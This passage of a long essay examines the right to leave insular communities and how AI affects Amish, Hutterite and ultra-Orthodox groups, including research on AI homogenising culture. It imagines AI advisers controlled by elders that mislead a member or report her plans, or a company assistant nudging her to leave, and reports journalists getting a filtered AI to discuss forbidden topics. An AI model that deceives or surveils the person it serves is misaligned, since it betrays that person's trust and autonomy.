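Most Hutterites never chose to live in a colony, but Kukathas's argument doesn't require that they did. As Norton explains, Kukathas values association because it lets people live by their beliefs, whether or not they came to those beliefs freely. That is reasonable for a devout adult, but a nine-year-old girl is living by her parents' beliefs and can't leave. If she gains the right to leave at eighteen, the colony has eighteen years to shape her beliefs before she can decide whether to use it.

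The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known objection to the claim that staying means accepting. A woman who has learned from birth that she is inferior may stay because she doesn't think she deserves better. Okin's examples include ultra-Orthodox girls, whose schooling prepares them to support the religious life of boys and men. Kukathas agrees that communities shape their members in this way, but he replies that outsiders who dismiss a woman's wishes as the product of her upbringing also deny her a voice.

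Both of them have a point, and we can check what women want without dismissing their answers. *Susan Okin Responds* calls for independent discussions with the women of any group whose spokesmen claim special rights, especially the young ones, who have the most at stake and often disagree with one another. Their answers may surprise outsiders. Parekh's *Varied Moral World* describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated.

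Even a well-informed member who stays may not accept every rule. A Hutterite woman might love her church and her children and still object to the rule that only men vote on colony business. Her staying suggests that she prefers the colony as a whole to life outside, but it is little evidence that she accepts that rule.

Kukathas's claim about legitimacy is weaker than the argument requires. He says that acquiescence gives a practice "a certain minimal legitimacy", so the state should be particularly careful about overriding it. The practice may still deserve criticism or reform. This is plausible, but a state could take that care and still ban a custom of marrying girls off at fifteen.

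Whether people can escape by leaving depends on what counts as being free to leave. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, distinguishes three answers. Kukathas thinks a legal right to leave is enough. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also requires that members know what the larger society offers and have the general skills to succeed in it, so their children would have to learn a core curriculum. Okin thinks the state must also act against sexist customs and stereotypes that make it hard for women to leave. Her article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) calls for "realistic rights of exit".

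A woman with no money, little schooling and no acquaintances outside the colony is free to leave by Kukathas's standard, which is so easy to meet that meeting it proves very little. Few traditional communities would meet Okin's standard, and the state would have to reform most of them. Parekh reads her as wanting minorities to reform themselves before they receive any group rights, which he calls impractical, dangerous and counterproductive. Raz's standard seems to me the best of the three for testing whether a person could leave, though it leaves out money and family.

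### Kukathas on the state as the greater danger

Okin objects that a state that leaves groups alone also leaves the men who run them in charge, and that families can bully their daughters in private. Kukathas concedes that his kind of toleration permits this, but he disagrees about the remedy. He argues that people who can seize power in a village are also better placed than its weaker members to seize power in the capital, and that elites often have more in common with one another than with ordinary people. For example, a ministry that set up an office to protect women in religious communities might mostly consult the bishops and elders who already knew how to lobby it.

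He also points to the harm well-meaning governments have done. For much of the twentieth century, Australian officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. Many officials believed this would spare the children stigma and give them a better education. The removals traumatised the children and their parents, and the practice began to end only in the 1970s.

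Milder measures can backfire too. According to the political theorist Cécile Laborde's analysis, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), the French ban on headscarves in state schools encouraged some parents to move their daughters to religious schools, where the girls would meet fewer people with other views.

The Australian case is a strong argument against letting officials remove children to change a culture, but a weaker one against Okin's proposals as a whole. Kukathas himself approves of British courts that annulled forced marriages when the brides appealed to them.

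Kukathas's right to leave also needs an umpire to enforce it, so the dispute is about how much the umpire may do. His warning suggests that powers used only at a member's request, such as annulling her marriage or recovering her identity papers, are preferable to powers that officials can use on their own initiative, such as inspecting homes. Okin identified the drawback, which is that a frightened daughter may never reach the court. It is also hard to see what a court could do for the bride Kukathas describes, who doesn't want to marry but sincerely believes that it is her duty to obey her parents.

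### Kymlicka's two kinds of group rights

Kymlicka thinks people need a secure culture of their own to have meaningful choices. He therefore defends a minority's claims to external protections, which limit what outsiders can do to the group, for example by stopping them from buying up its land. But he rejects internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members can do, for example by punishing those who change religion.

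The distinction works well for many minorities. Kymlicka points out that most minorities, such as the Québécois, want to take part in modern liberal society in their own language, so they have little need for internal restrictions. He names the Hutterites, the Amish and Hasidic Jews as exceptions.

In a colony, however, common ownership often both keeps the farm together and makes it harder to leave. No member can sell a field to a developer, and someone who leaves has nothing to sell. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled Hutterites a share of their colony's assets. If the judges had decided the other way, a few departures could have forced the colony to sell land.

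In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley argues that Okin and Kymlicka disagree mostly about an empirical question, namely how common and how serious conflicts are between a group's rights and the rights of its women. She thinks the trouble with cultural rights goes deeper than Okin's criticism. The colony's common ownership of land supports her view, since it would restrict members even if men and women had equal power.

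### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) shows how these theories apply to teenagers. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers in Green County, two of them Old Order Amish and one from a related Mennonite church, took their children out of school after eighth grade, at 14 or 15. A county court fined each father five dollars.

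The fathers accepted reading, writing and arithmetic but objected to high school because it taught competition and worldly success and took children away from the community at the age when they were supposed to learn farm or household work and prepare for baptism. Before the trial, their lawyer suggested an arrangement already used in Pennsylvania, in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent rejected it as not "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling.

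Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the seven justices who took part, ruled for the fathers. He accepted expert testimony that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish community. The state had good reasons to want educated, self-supporting citizens. But the Amish gave their children eight years of school followed by practical training, and they had supported themselves for more than two centuries. Burger weighed a serious threat to their religion against the small benefit of one or two more years of school.

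Wisconsin also argued that some children would leave the Amish and be unprepared for life outside. Burger called this speculative. He saw no evidence that those who left became a burden on society, and he expected employers to value their skills and work habits. But a young woman can avoid becoming a burden and still have very few choices, especially if she was trained to be a farmer's wife. Justice Byron White, who joined the ruling but found the case close, thought the state could legitimately want to give these children an option besides the life they already knew, since some of them might wish to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists.

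Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked most of the children for their views. Frieda Yoder, aged 15, had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller had not testified, and he wanted new hearings for them. He wrote that "the future of the student, not the future of the parents" was at risk. He added that a survey had found only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin, so asking them all would not be very hard. He also cited reports that 30% to 50% of members left some Amish communities, far more than figures for today's Amish suggest.

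Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and had never claimed that any child wanted to stay in school. He left open what should happen if one did. Douglas's proposal also has a practical weakness, because a 14-year-old who testifies while her father is on trial may not feel free to contradict him. A private conversation of the kind Okin recommends would be better evidence of what she wants.

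The theorists did not all discuss the case in these works, so the first four rows of the table are inferences from their positions.

| Position | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kukathas | The parents win | The state should not decide what a community teaches; he would tolerate even communities that leave children illiterate |
| Raz | It depends on the evidence | Eight years of school might or might not teach enough about other ways of life and the skills they require |
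| Kymlicka | The state probably wins | Keeping teenagers out of school restricts the group's own members, though he notes that some liberals would make an exception for the Amish |
| Okin | The state wins, and may have to do more | Two extra years of school would not change customs that keep women dependent |
| Douglas | Ask each child first | The child will live with the result |

The ruling offers little protection to most small divergent cultures. Burger wrote that few other religious groups could make such a convincing case, and stressed the Amish record of three centuries. He also said that a way of life based on philosophy rather than religion, like Henry Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not qualify. Douglas objected to this narrow view of religion. On Burger's reasoning, a secular commune such as Twin Oaks could not have claimed the same exemption, however sincere its members.

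Part of Burger's opinion also poses a problem for the argument from the right to leave. The fathers could have moved, since at least six states, including Iowa, required no more than an eighth-grade education. Burger refused to count this against them, because forcing religious minorities to migrate was one of the evils that the Constitution's religion clauses were meant to prevent. But if the freedom to move to Iowa doesn't justify Wisconsin's power over an Amish family, it is odd to say that the freedom to move to town fully justifies the family's power over a daughter. A defender could answer that a state has police and prisons, while a church can only exclude people. That difference is real, but the family could have taken its relatives and its faith to Iowa, whereas the daughter would probably have to leave both behind.

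### What leaving takes in practice

In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) notes that the nature and scope of a right to leave depend on the group, the society outside, and the role and status of the person who wants to go. To leave a Hutterite colony, for example, an eighteen-year-old woman would need to know what else she could do with her life, and have some education, money, a place to live, and protection from anyone who tried to punish her.

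An AI adviser could affect all five. The table compares an adviser that works for her with one that the colony's elders control. Its entries are inferences about what such systems could do, not findings from communities that have used them.

| What she needs | How her own adviser could help | How the elders' adviser could hinder her |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | Describe jobs, towns and less strict churches, and answer questions for as long as she likes | Tell her only about leavers who ended up poor or lonely, even if every story is true |
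| Education | Teach her the subjects she missed and prepare her for exams | Stop at eighth grade, or teach only what colony work requires |
| Money | Explain wages and benefits, and help her apply for jobs and grants | Understate what she could earn, or tell the elders that she is saving |
| Somewhere to go | Find a hostel, or put her in touch with people who left earlier | Block those contacts |
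| Freedom from retaliation | Explain her legal rights and help her keep a record of threats | Warn her family before she is ready to go |

Her own adviser would help most with knowledge and education, which Raz's standard requires. It could teach her the years of high school she missed, without the rival students and hostile teachers that the Amish parents feared. It would help less with money and housing, since it could search for a hostel but couldn't provide a bed if they were all full. Somebody would still have to pay for her first few months. In the imagined archipelago on Slate Star Codex, UniGov does this in part by offering everyone a free ticket and an open capital city.

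No adviser could make her mother keep speaking to her. A court can punish threats and violence, but a mother who breaks off contact is using her freedom of association, which is also what Kukathas bases the community's authority on. So leaving would still mean a great loss for someone whose whole family lives in the colony, even if AI helped with everything else.

The elders' adviser could leave her worse off than having no adviser at all. The elders might learn of her doubts before anyone else did, through the kind of monitoring that Shlegeris's pastor was offered. Without the adviser, she could at least keep her doubts to herself or confide in a cousin.

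An adviser should be independent of the elders, but should also have nothing to gain from whether a member stays or leaves. Survey & Range's *The Archipelago* (2026) observes that every archipelago depends on consent, and that persuasion and seduction make consent hard to define. This applies to leaving as well as staying. If a company earns more from people who live in town and buy things, its assistant might talk a contented woman into leaving.

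A state could offer a narrower service, a confidential adviser that answered any member's practical questions about leaving. It would never start a conversation or give an opinion on the colony's faith. This fits Kukathas's warning fairly well, because officials would act only when a member asked. I think it is the least that a community should accept if it relies on the right to leave to justify its authority. But it would do nothing for a woman who had never thought of leaving. An adviser that told every child about other ways of life would reach such women in childhood, but it would also bring into their homes much of the worldly influence that the fathers in Green County broke the law to keep out.

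## What AI changes in the conditions small communities depend on

The Amish fathers in Green County wanted their teenagers at home partly to learn farm and household work. If machines did most of that work, parents would need another reason to keep a fifteen-year-old out of school, and the teenager would have one less reason to stay in the community.

Several conditions have helped small communities last, including joint work, believable signs of commitment, outside wages too low to draw many members away, land or other shared wealth, and authority over the young. No community has yet lived with AI that does most of its work, so claims about how AI will change these conditions are inferences from groups that lived by human labour. Some groups have already made rules about AI, though, and those rules are documented.

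### When machines do the work

In the commune of ninety, a member who skips an hour's work loses only 20 cents, so the others have to worry about free riders. If the commune buys machines that grow the food, keep the accounts and clean the kitchen, members have hardly any work left to shirk. This removes one of the main problems that demanding membership requirements may have solved. The commune might still want such requirements to keep out people who only want a share of its wealth.

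But the members would also need one another less. In *Cultures, communities, and atomization*, the blogger thiagovscoelho (2026) defines a community as a group whose members depend on each other because they lack alternatives. By this definition, communities dissolve as people get richer. The blogger welcomes this because most people would rather not hide parts of themselves to fit in, but makes an exception for groups like the Amish, who gave up some alternatives on purpose.

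People also need company, and AI can provide a kind of it. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), a report from Israel, quotes Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who opposes AI, about a man who hadn't spoken to his wife for four months. The man said she had heart-to-heart talks with an AI system and didn't need him. This is a second-hand story about one marriage, but if AI can replace conversation with a husband, it could also replace visits from neighbours.

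A community can keep doing work together for its own sake. Latter-day Saint (Mormon) congregations have no professional clergy. *Why Latter-day Saints Have Strong Communities*, an essay by a member of the church, explains that a lay bishop gives people jobs, such as teaching Sunday school or planning activities, usually for a few years. About 100 adults attend a typical congregation. The church splits larger ones, which wouldn't have enough jobs for everyone. Amateurs sometimes teach badly, but the writer thinks having a job turns "the church I go to" into "my church".

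An AI tutor might give a better lesson than a nervous electrician, but then the electrician would have nothing to prepare and less reason to come. The commune could keep its dishwashing rota after buying the machines, but it would have free riders again, and they could justify skipping their turns more easily because everybody would know that a machine could wash the dishes.

### Signs of commitment that AI can fake

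With AI, uncommitted people can easily produce written signs of commitment. WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, reported a survey of senior Protestant clergy in which 12% were comfortable using AI to write sermons and 43% saw merit in using it for preparation and research. A congregation that once took a good sermon as evidence of a week's effort can no longer be sure that the minister made that effort.

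Ultra-Orthodox Jews value the toil of religious study (*ameilut*) as well as its results. In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene quotes a leader who objects to getting a talk for the Sabbath table from AI "at the push of a button". He wants the speaker to open the book, find a question and work out an answer. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints takes a similar position. Its *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced a handbook update stating that AI can't replace divine inspiration or the work a person must do to receive it.

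The effects in the table are inferences.

| Sign of commitment | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|
| A sermon, or a letter asking to join | Anyone can produce a moving one in seconds |
| Knowledge of doctrine | Easier to fake in writing, but also easier to acquire |
| Years of religious study instead of a job | A smaller sacrifice if most jobs pay little |
| Doing without AI | A larger sacrifice as AI becomes more useful, but hard to check |
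| Daily attendance, manual work, sitting with the dying | Still takes the member's own time and presence |

The long religious study that Berman described in Israel was a convincing sacrifice partly because the men could have been earning wages instead. If AI pushed wages down far enough, a man with little faith might study too, because he had nothing better to do, and the community would have to ask for a different sacrifice.

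Abstinence from a technology is already hard to verify. Many ultra-Orthodox Jews carry a "kosher" phone, which filters the internet or has no browser. According to The Yeshiva World's *“Arrogance:” Shas Party Slams Justice Amit Over Remarks About Kosher Phones* (2026), the Israeli judge Yitzchak Amit said in court that many of them carry it "for show" and have a smartphone in the other pocket. Shas, an ultra-Orthodox party, called this arrogant, and the commentator Suri Roth replied that Amit was generalising from a joke. None of them gave figures. If Amit is even partly right, a community that wanted to treat abstinence from AI as a sign of commitment would have to monitor its members, and might use AI to do so.

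### Lower wages and a basic income

The five-member commune shows how wages could matter. Each member gets an equal share of the income plus a benefit of 25 from common wealth. The first row of the table is the original case, and the other two show ways AI might change what people can earn, assuming that work is worth the same inside the commune as outside and that the benefit stays at 25.

| Effect of AI | What the five produce | Value of staying | What the top producer could earn outside | Result |
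|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 125 | 140 | Leaves |
| Halves everybody's pay | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 75 | 70 | Stays |
| Halves most people's pay but raises one person's | 30, 40, 50, 60, 320 | 125 | 320 | Leaves |

If AI lowers pay for everyone, the commune keeps its best workers without changing anything. But if a few people become far more valuable because they are good at directing AI, the commune will lose them. In this example, the other four are left with an equal share of 45, or 70 with the benefit from common wealth. Communes with equal pay have always been at risk of losing members with marketable skills. Christian History Institute's *Common wealth?* describes Frank Messenger, a member of a religious commune in Wisconsin that sold a popular calendar. When the leaders decided to print fewer, he left, took several skilled printers with him and produced the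 calendar himself.

A basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, would matter most to the member who produces 60. Suppose living alone costs at least 80. She can't afford to leave now. With a basic income of 30 she could, though she might still prefer the commune. The top producer's calculation wouldn't change if the commune shared the payments equally, because each member would get the same amount whether she stayed or left.

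A basic income could also reduce the number of people who join. Christian History Institute reports that the Shakers got fewer needy converts after welfare reforms in England and America. The preacher Father Divine's Peace Mission drew followers into more than a hundred communities during the Depression and declined in the prosperity after the Second World War. Losing needy recruits may not be a disaster, since the men who joined the Shakers in hard times were less likely to stay. But a celibate group has no children to replace its members, so it can't be very selective about converts.

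### Does wealth help people start communities?

In 2025 Scott Alexander, who had imagined the archipelago under UniGov, asked why so few Americans withdraw from a mainstream culture that so many of them complain about. He estimated that probably fewer than 10% belong to a close community with strong values. According to *Why Latter-day Saints Have Strong Communities*, which quotes him, his best guess was that a lack of money stops the rest. Very committed people can manage without money, but it helps the less committed. If he is right, an economy that AI made much richer could produce many new communities.

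The Latter-day Saint writer disputes both the number and the explanation. About 25% of Americans attend religious services every week, and 13% take part in a weekly prayer or study group. Whether that contradicts Alexander depends on how close a community has to be, since attending a weekly service involves much less than living in a Yiddish-speaking neighbourhood. The writer thinks Americans now lack initiative rather than money. The early Mormons had very little money. Joseph Smith, their founder, may never have owned more than he owed, yet he built a city of more than 10,000 people, and many of the pioneers who later went to Utah pulled handcarts because they couldn't afford wagons.

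The handcarts are weaker evidence against Alexander than they seem, because he already made an exception for the very committed. His claim is about people who would like to live among friends but wouldn't cross a continent on foot to do it. A more serious problem is that such people might not form lasting communities, because if money lets the half-committed join, it removes some of the screening that sacrifice used to provide.

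Other readers doubted that the difficulty lies in founding communities. A commenter on Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, argued that people can still join strong communities quite easily. A former Mormon, commenting on *Why Latter-day Saints Have Strong Communities*, agreed that the church's methods produce community but thought they required giving up too much individual freedom. If many people feel that way, more money won't persuade them to join.

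Some historical evidence supports Alexander. Christian History Institute notes that land in America was relatively cheap and that people who could afford to buy it founded almost all the communal societies there. But wealth can also end a community. The women who founded the Woman's Commonwealth in Texas in the 1860s left comfortable homes, and often husbands, to live by divine revelation. By 1899 the group had about $200,000, and its members retired to the Washington area to pursue cultural interests.

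### Land when labour is cheap

If machines do most of the work, income will go mainly to whoever owns the machines and the land. A colony that already owns a large farm could do very well, because its common wealth would grow while outside wages fell. It could then meet Abramitzky's condition for equal sharing without making any new rules. Leaving would also become more painful, because a member who left would give up a share in a valuable farm and find that her own work was worth little.

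Members might then stay for the income, as some people stay in a family business. They would also have a reason to turn newcomers away, since each one would reduce the others' shares. George Rapp's Harmonists, German Pietists who became prominent merchants in Indiana, gradually made it impossible for members who left to recover their property, partly to keep the community financially stable. The community flourished until its last original members died in 1890.

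Communities that still need to buy land, such as Hutterite colonies about to divide, would face the opposite problem. If demand from data centres and investors raised land prices, colonies might have to stay together longer than is good for them, or have fewer children. Governments can also restrict land purchases, as a Canadian law of 1942 temporarily did to the Hutterites, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

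### An Amish congregation and a phone number

Groups that restrict technology already have procedures they could apply to AI. The Amish have no central authority, and some 2,600 churches in America each make their own decisions about technology, as the journalist Erik German explains in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). German visited an Old Order congregation in Holmes County, Ohio, that decided collectively to forbid smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar electricity and internet access with religious filtering.

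These rules cover devices and services that the congregation knew about, but people have reached chatbots in other ways. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, which discusses German's article, describes how Lewis Wengerd, 21, whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone to research an excavating machine for his employer. Daniel Wengerd, the minister, used a chatbot to help write a Valentine's note to his wife. She noticed that it was too eloquent to be his, but was touched anyway.

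Such use is still rare. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the web and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people. The estimate may leave out people like Lewis who need only a telephone.

No Amish church appears to have published a ruling on AI by December 2026, though some of the 2,600 churches may have ruled without announcing it. The pressure to allow AI comes largely from business. Michigan Public (2013) reported that the Amish were adopting technology faster because more of them ran businesses instead of farming. One deli owner, who kept his accounts with pencil and paper, said he would love to have accounting software. Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026)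 questions whether anyone can judge AI products one at a time, because companies will have invented several more before a community has finished discussing the first. It suggests deciding about the whole category instead.

### Six phones in a Hutterite colony

A council of five to seven men makes the decisions in a Hutterite colony, according to EBSCO. Colonies generally welcome machines that help with farming and reject technology they consider harmful, but a mobile phone can fit both descriptions.

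Christianity Today describes a dispute over phones at the Hutterite colony in Martinsdale, Montana, in about 2007. The colony owned six phones for business and regulated their use. Elsie Wipf, the head preacher's daughter, broke the rules by getting her own, and sent more than 150 text messages in the first two days. Relatives and friends who had left the colony often offered to pay the monthly phone bills of those who stayed. The elders worried that constant texting would make the farm less productive. By 2013, according to Christian History Institute, mobile phones and the internet were entering individual Hutterite homes.

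No Hutterite ruling on AI seems to be public, but the dispute suggests how a basic income might affect a colony. A colony can ration phones fairly easily while its members have no money of their own, but gifts from people who had left were enough to weaken that control. A state that paid every adult directly would weaken it much more, unless members handed the money over to the colony. Most would probably do so at first, but a young woman who wanted an AI adviser could pay for one.

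### What ultra-Orthodox leaders have decided

Ultra-Orthodox Jews have no central authority either, but their rabbis have made far more rules about AI. Their long struggle with the internet gave them a precedent. In 2012 some 40,000 men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce it. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that the rabbis first wanted a total ban but soon realised it was impossible and settled for filters. Companies then developed a range of kosher devices. By 2026 online business had become what Keene calls the "economic lifeblood" of these communities.

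Then rabbis learned that people could reach chatbots by calling or texting from kosher phones. More than a dozen leaders met in Lakewood, New Jersey, on January 4, 2026. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* lists what they agreed to. The table also draws on Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the same outlet's fuller reports on Gur and Karlin-Stolin, and Byron's *The Jewish Case Against AI* (2026).

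| Group | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Karlin-Stolin Hasidim | 2025 | Teenagers may not use AI themselves, but parents may ask it a question and pass on a checked answer. Adults may look up specific, necessary information, but should not seek rulings on religious law |
| Rabbis in Lakewood | January 2026 | A day of prayer and fasting, firm limits in schools, and phones that block AI |
| Gur Hasidim | February 2026 | No conversation with AI, even for work. Some tools that only produce output, such as images, are allowed under supervision |
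| Satmar Hasidim | May 2026 | The leader told followers to avoid phones that come with AI apps |

These decisions bind only those who accept the rabbis who made them, and Byron notes that other ultra-Orthodox groups mocked the attempted ban. NEWSru.co.il reports that representatives of the Chabad movement even asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel for a chatbot in 2025, which led to Rav Dicta, a system that answers questions using rabbinic literature. Koppel says it is mainly for study and shouldn't replace a rabbi.

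Enforcement is easier in Israel than in America. In Israel, a rabbis' committee can block numbers on kosher phone lines, and Israel National News says America has no equivalent. The blocking has gone well beyond chatbots. The Jerusalem Post relayed a report that phone companies had blocked tens of thousands of numbers on kosher phones, including some that a person in danger might need, such as a suicide prevention hotline and the Child Welfare Council. One company said that the rabbis' committee decides what to block.

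American phone makers have started selling phones that block chatbots. By February 2026, Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for ultra-Orthodox educators, listed several. It argues that a chatbot has the most influence over someone who has no other internet access. An office worker uses it for particular tasks, but a child whose phone offers nothing else will ask it about everything. If that is right, communities that keep out the rest of the internet could give a chatbot more influence over their members once they have access to one.

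Some of this caution is now ordinary. New York City's public schools blocked AI for about 600,000 younger pupils in September 2026, and Los Angeles suspended its use on school devices for the year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). A strict community that kept chatbots from its children would therefore look less eccentric to a judge than the Amish fathers did when they rejected high school. But it would still have to justify keeping the restriction after the children had grown up.

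The filters don't work very well so far. Spiriton describes how reporters in Bnei Brak, an ultra-Orthodox city, tested a computer with the strictest level of filtering. Within minutes they had got an AI model to discuss atheism and the harms of conversion therapy. When they posed as a student unsure about military service, which his rabbis forbade, the model encouraged him to enlist. The reporters invented these questions, so the test shows what a determined user can get past the filter, but not what students usually ask.

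Spiriton also interviewed Malki, a 21-year-old woman who had left an insular Hasidic community about a year earlier. She grew up believing that the organisations that help people who leave were monstrous, and she didn't dare contact them until a year after leaving. AI helped her think about jobs, relationships and how to tell her parents. She had already been considering leaving, so AI may have made the decision easier to carry out rather than caused it. Even so, it gave her the knowledge of alternatives that Raz requires, without anyone in her community having agreed to it.

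Work keeps giving people in these communities reasons to let AI in. A man named David told Spiriton that several of his friends had removed their strict filters because the filters made AI useless for their jobs. If AI left most people without jobs but with a basic income, rabbis could refuse such exceptions with much less harm to their followers. The income that would help a young woman leave her community could also help the community keep AI out.

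For now, many believers are not following the bans. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, reported by NEWSru.co.il, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in America used AI at least once a week, and two thirds had asked it about Jewish law. People who answer such surveys are probably less strict than average, so the true figures may be much lower. But many believers evidently now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a rabbi who knew them.

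## What studies show about AI and cultural sameness

People in many different communities who ask the same chatbot the same question may get much the same answer, but they won't necessarily come to live the same way. Homogenisation is a fall in the differences between people's or groups' expression, choices or values. Researchers who study it have measured how similar AI systems' answers are, how similar the texts people write with AI are, what people believe afterwards, and how similar whole cultures become.

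Similar AI answers don't always lead to similar texts, similar texts don't always change what readers value, and a change in some readers' values doesn't always change their culture. Suppose teachers in a hundred schools ask an assistant for a story about honesty, and all of them get one about a boy who finds a wallet and returns it. A Hutterite teacher might rewrite it so that the boy breaks a tractor and admits it, so her text would still differ from the others. If she keeps the wallet, her pupils may enjoy the story without starting to want money of their own. If a few do start to want it, the colony may still persuade them otherwise, as it has with restless teenagers before. To show that AI makes cultures alike, a researcher would have to follow the effect through every step or measure the cultures directly.

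### How alike AI systems' answers are

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people tests of verbal creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were more alike than the people's. When the researchers raised the randomness settings to get more variety, the chatbots produced nonsense. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* reports that a team led by Liwei Jiang found different models converging on the same ideas in open-ended tasks, sometimes in identical words. A community that dislikes one assistant's outlook may therefore gain little by switching to another.

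Repetition can make AI output even blander. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems made a picture from a text, described the picture, made a new picture from the description, and so on. A text about a prime minister under stress ended up as a picture of an empty room with fancy furniture. Nobody had retrained the systems, so repeated use alone caused the drift. But few people use AI this way, according to the article.

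These experiments were about ideas and pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested values, using 223 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviewed people in 57 countries between 2017 and 2020. They had AI agents answer as typical members of 19 national cultures, using 18 different models. In the main test, five agents answered as a Brazilian, a Chinese, a Mexican, a Nigerian and a New Zealander. Xu and colleagues scored the difference between two agents as

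100 × √(sum of squared gaps between their answers) ÷ √(sum of squared largest possible gaps)

and averaged the scores over all pairs. Two agents who were one step apart on every question, with four options each time, would score 33. For a human benchmark, Xu and colleagues applied the same formula to the most common answers in each of the five countries.

| Group of five | Diversity score |
|---|---|
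| Human benchmark | 44.07 |
| Most diverse mixture of models | about 37.8 |
| All on Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best single model) | 36.12 |
| All on Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 |
| All on GPT-5.4 | 25.06 |
| All on Qwen2.5-32B (the lowest) | 20.44 |

The mixture in the table is the most diverse of all 1.89 million ways to assign one of 18 models to each of five agents, but it closes only about a fifth of the gap between the best single model and the human benchmark. More capable models didn't generally score higher, and GPT-5.4 scored below two older and smaller OpenAI models. The true gap may be larger than the table suggests, because some of the measured diversity came from random variation in a model's answers.

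The agents became more alike when Xu and colleagues showed each one the others' answers before it answered again. Diversity fell by 1.27 points on average, and no group they followed over five rounds returned to its starting level. When they had agents choose four of thirteen public projects to fund, a high-diversity group spread its votes more widely than a low-diversity group, which concentrated on a few projects. The two groups represented different countries, though, which may explain part of the difference.

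A developer could easily overlook this problem if it checked separately whether its assistant suited Nigerians and whether it suited Brazilians. How closely the agents matched their own countries' typical answers was almost uncorrelated with how much they differed from one another (r = −0.12). Grok 3, for example, came fairly close to each country's answers but made the countries too similar.

The human benchmark uses each country's most common answers, so it can miss small cultures entirely. Canada's most common answers don't reflect the Hutterites, so a group of agents could match the human score exactly without representing a single Hutterite. Majority answers can also exaggerate the differences between countries. If 51% of people in one country and 49% in another say yes to a yes-or-no question, the benchmark treats the two countries as opposites. The experiment concerns how AI systems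 play Nigerians, so it doesn't show whether Nigerians who use AI are becoming more like New Zealanders.

### How alike people's texts become

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. On average, people's ideas, designs and texts were more alike when they used AI. The same researchers' conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation, which counts as small. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group will be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

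The effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when they listed creative uses for a paperclip. Most everyday requests, such as a lesson plan or a letter to the tax office, are closer to the transport problem. A few studies suggest that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, and that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. But Dolan notes that both findings rest on little data. The studies included little music, so it is unclear whether the result holds for hymns.

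People still have a good reason to accept AI's help, because it can improve their own work. Lee's *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (2026), a Korean essay on this research, describes a 2024 experiment in which 293 writers produced short stories, some alone and some with ideas from AI. Six hundred readers rated stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by unaided writers, but those stories also resembled one another more. Readers could notice the similarity only by comparing many stories.

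Cultural differences can shrink in the same way. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some got short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for a festival.

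Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the Indian and American texts were on a scale from −1 to 1. Similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To find out which group's writing had shifted toward the other's, they compared texts written with AI in each country with texts written without it in the other. AI moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12).

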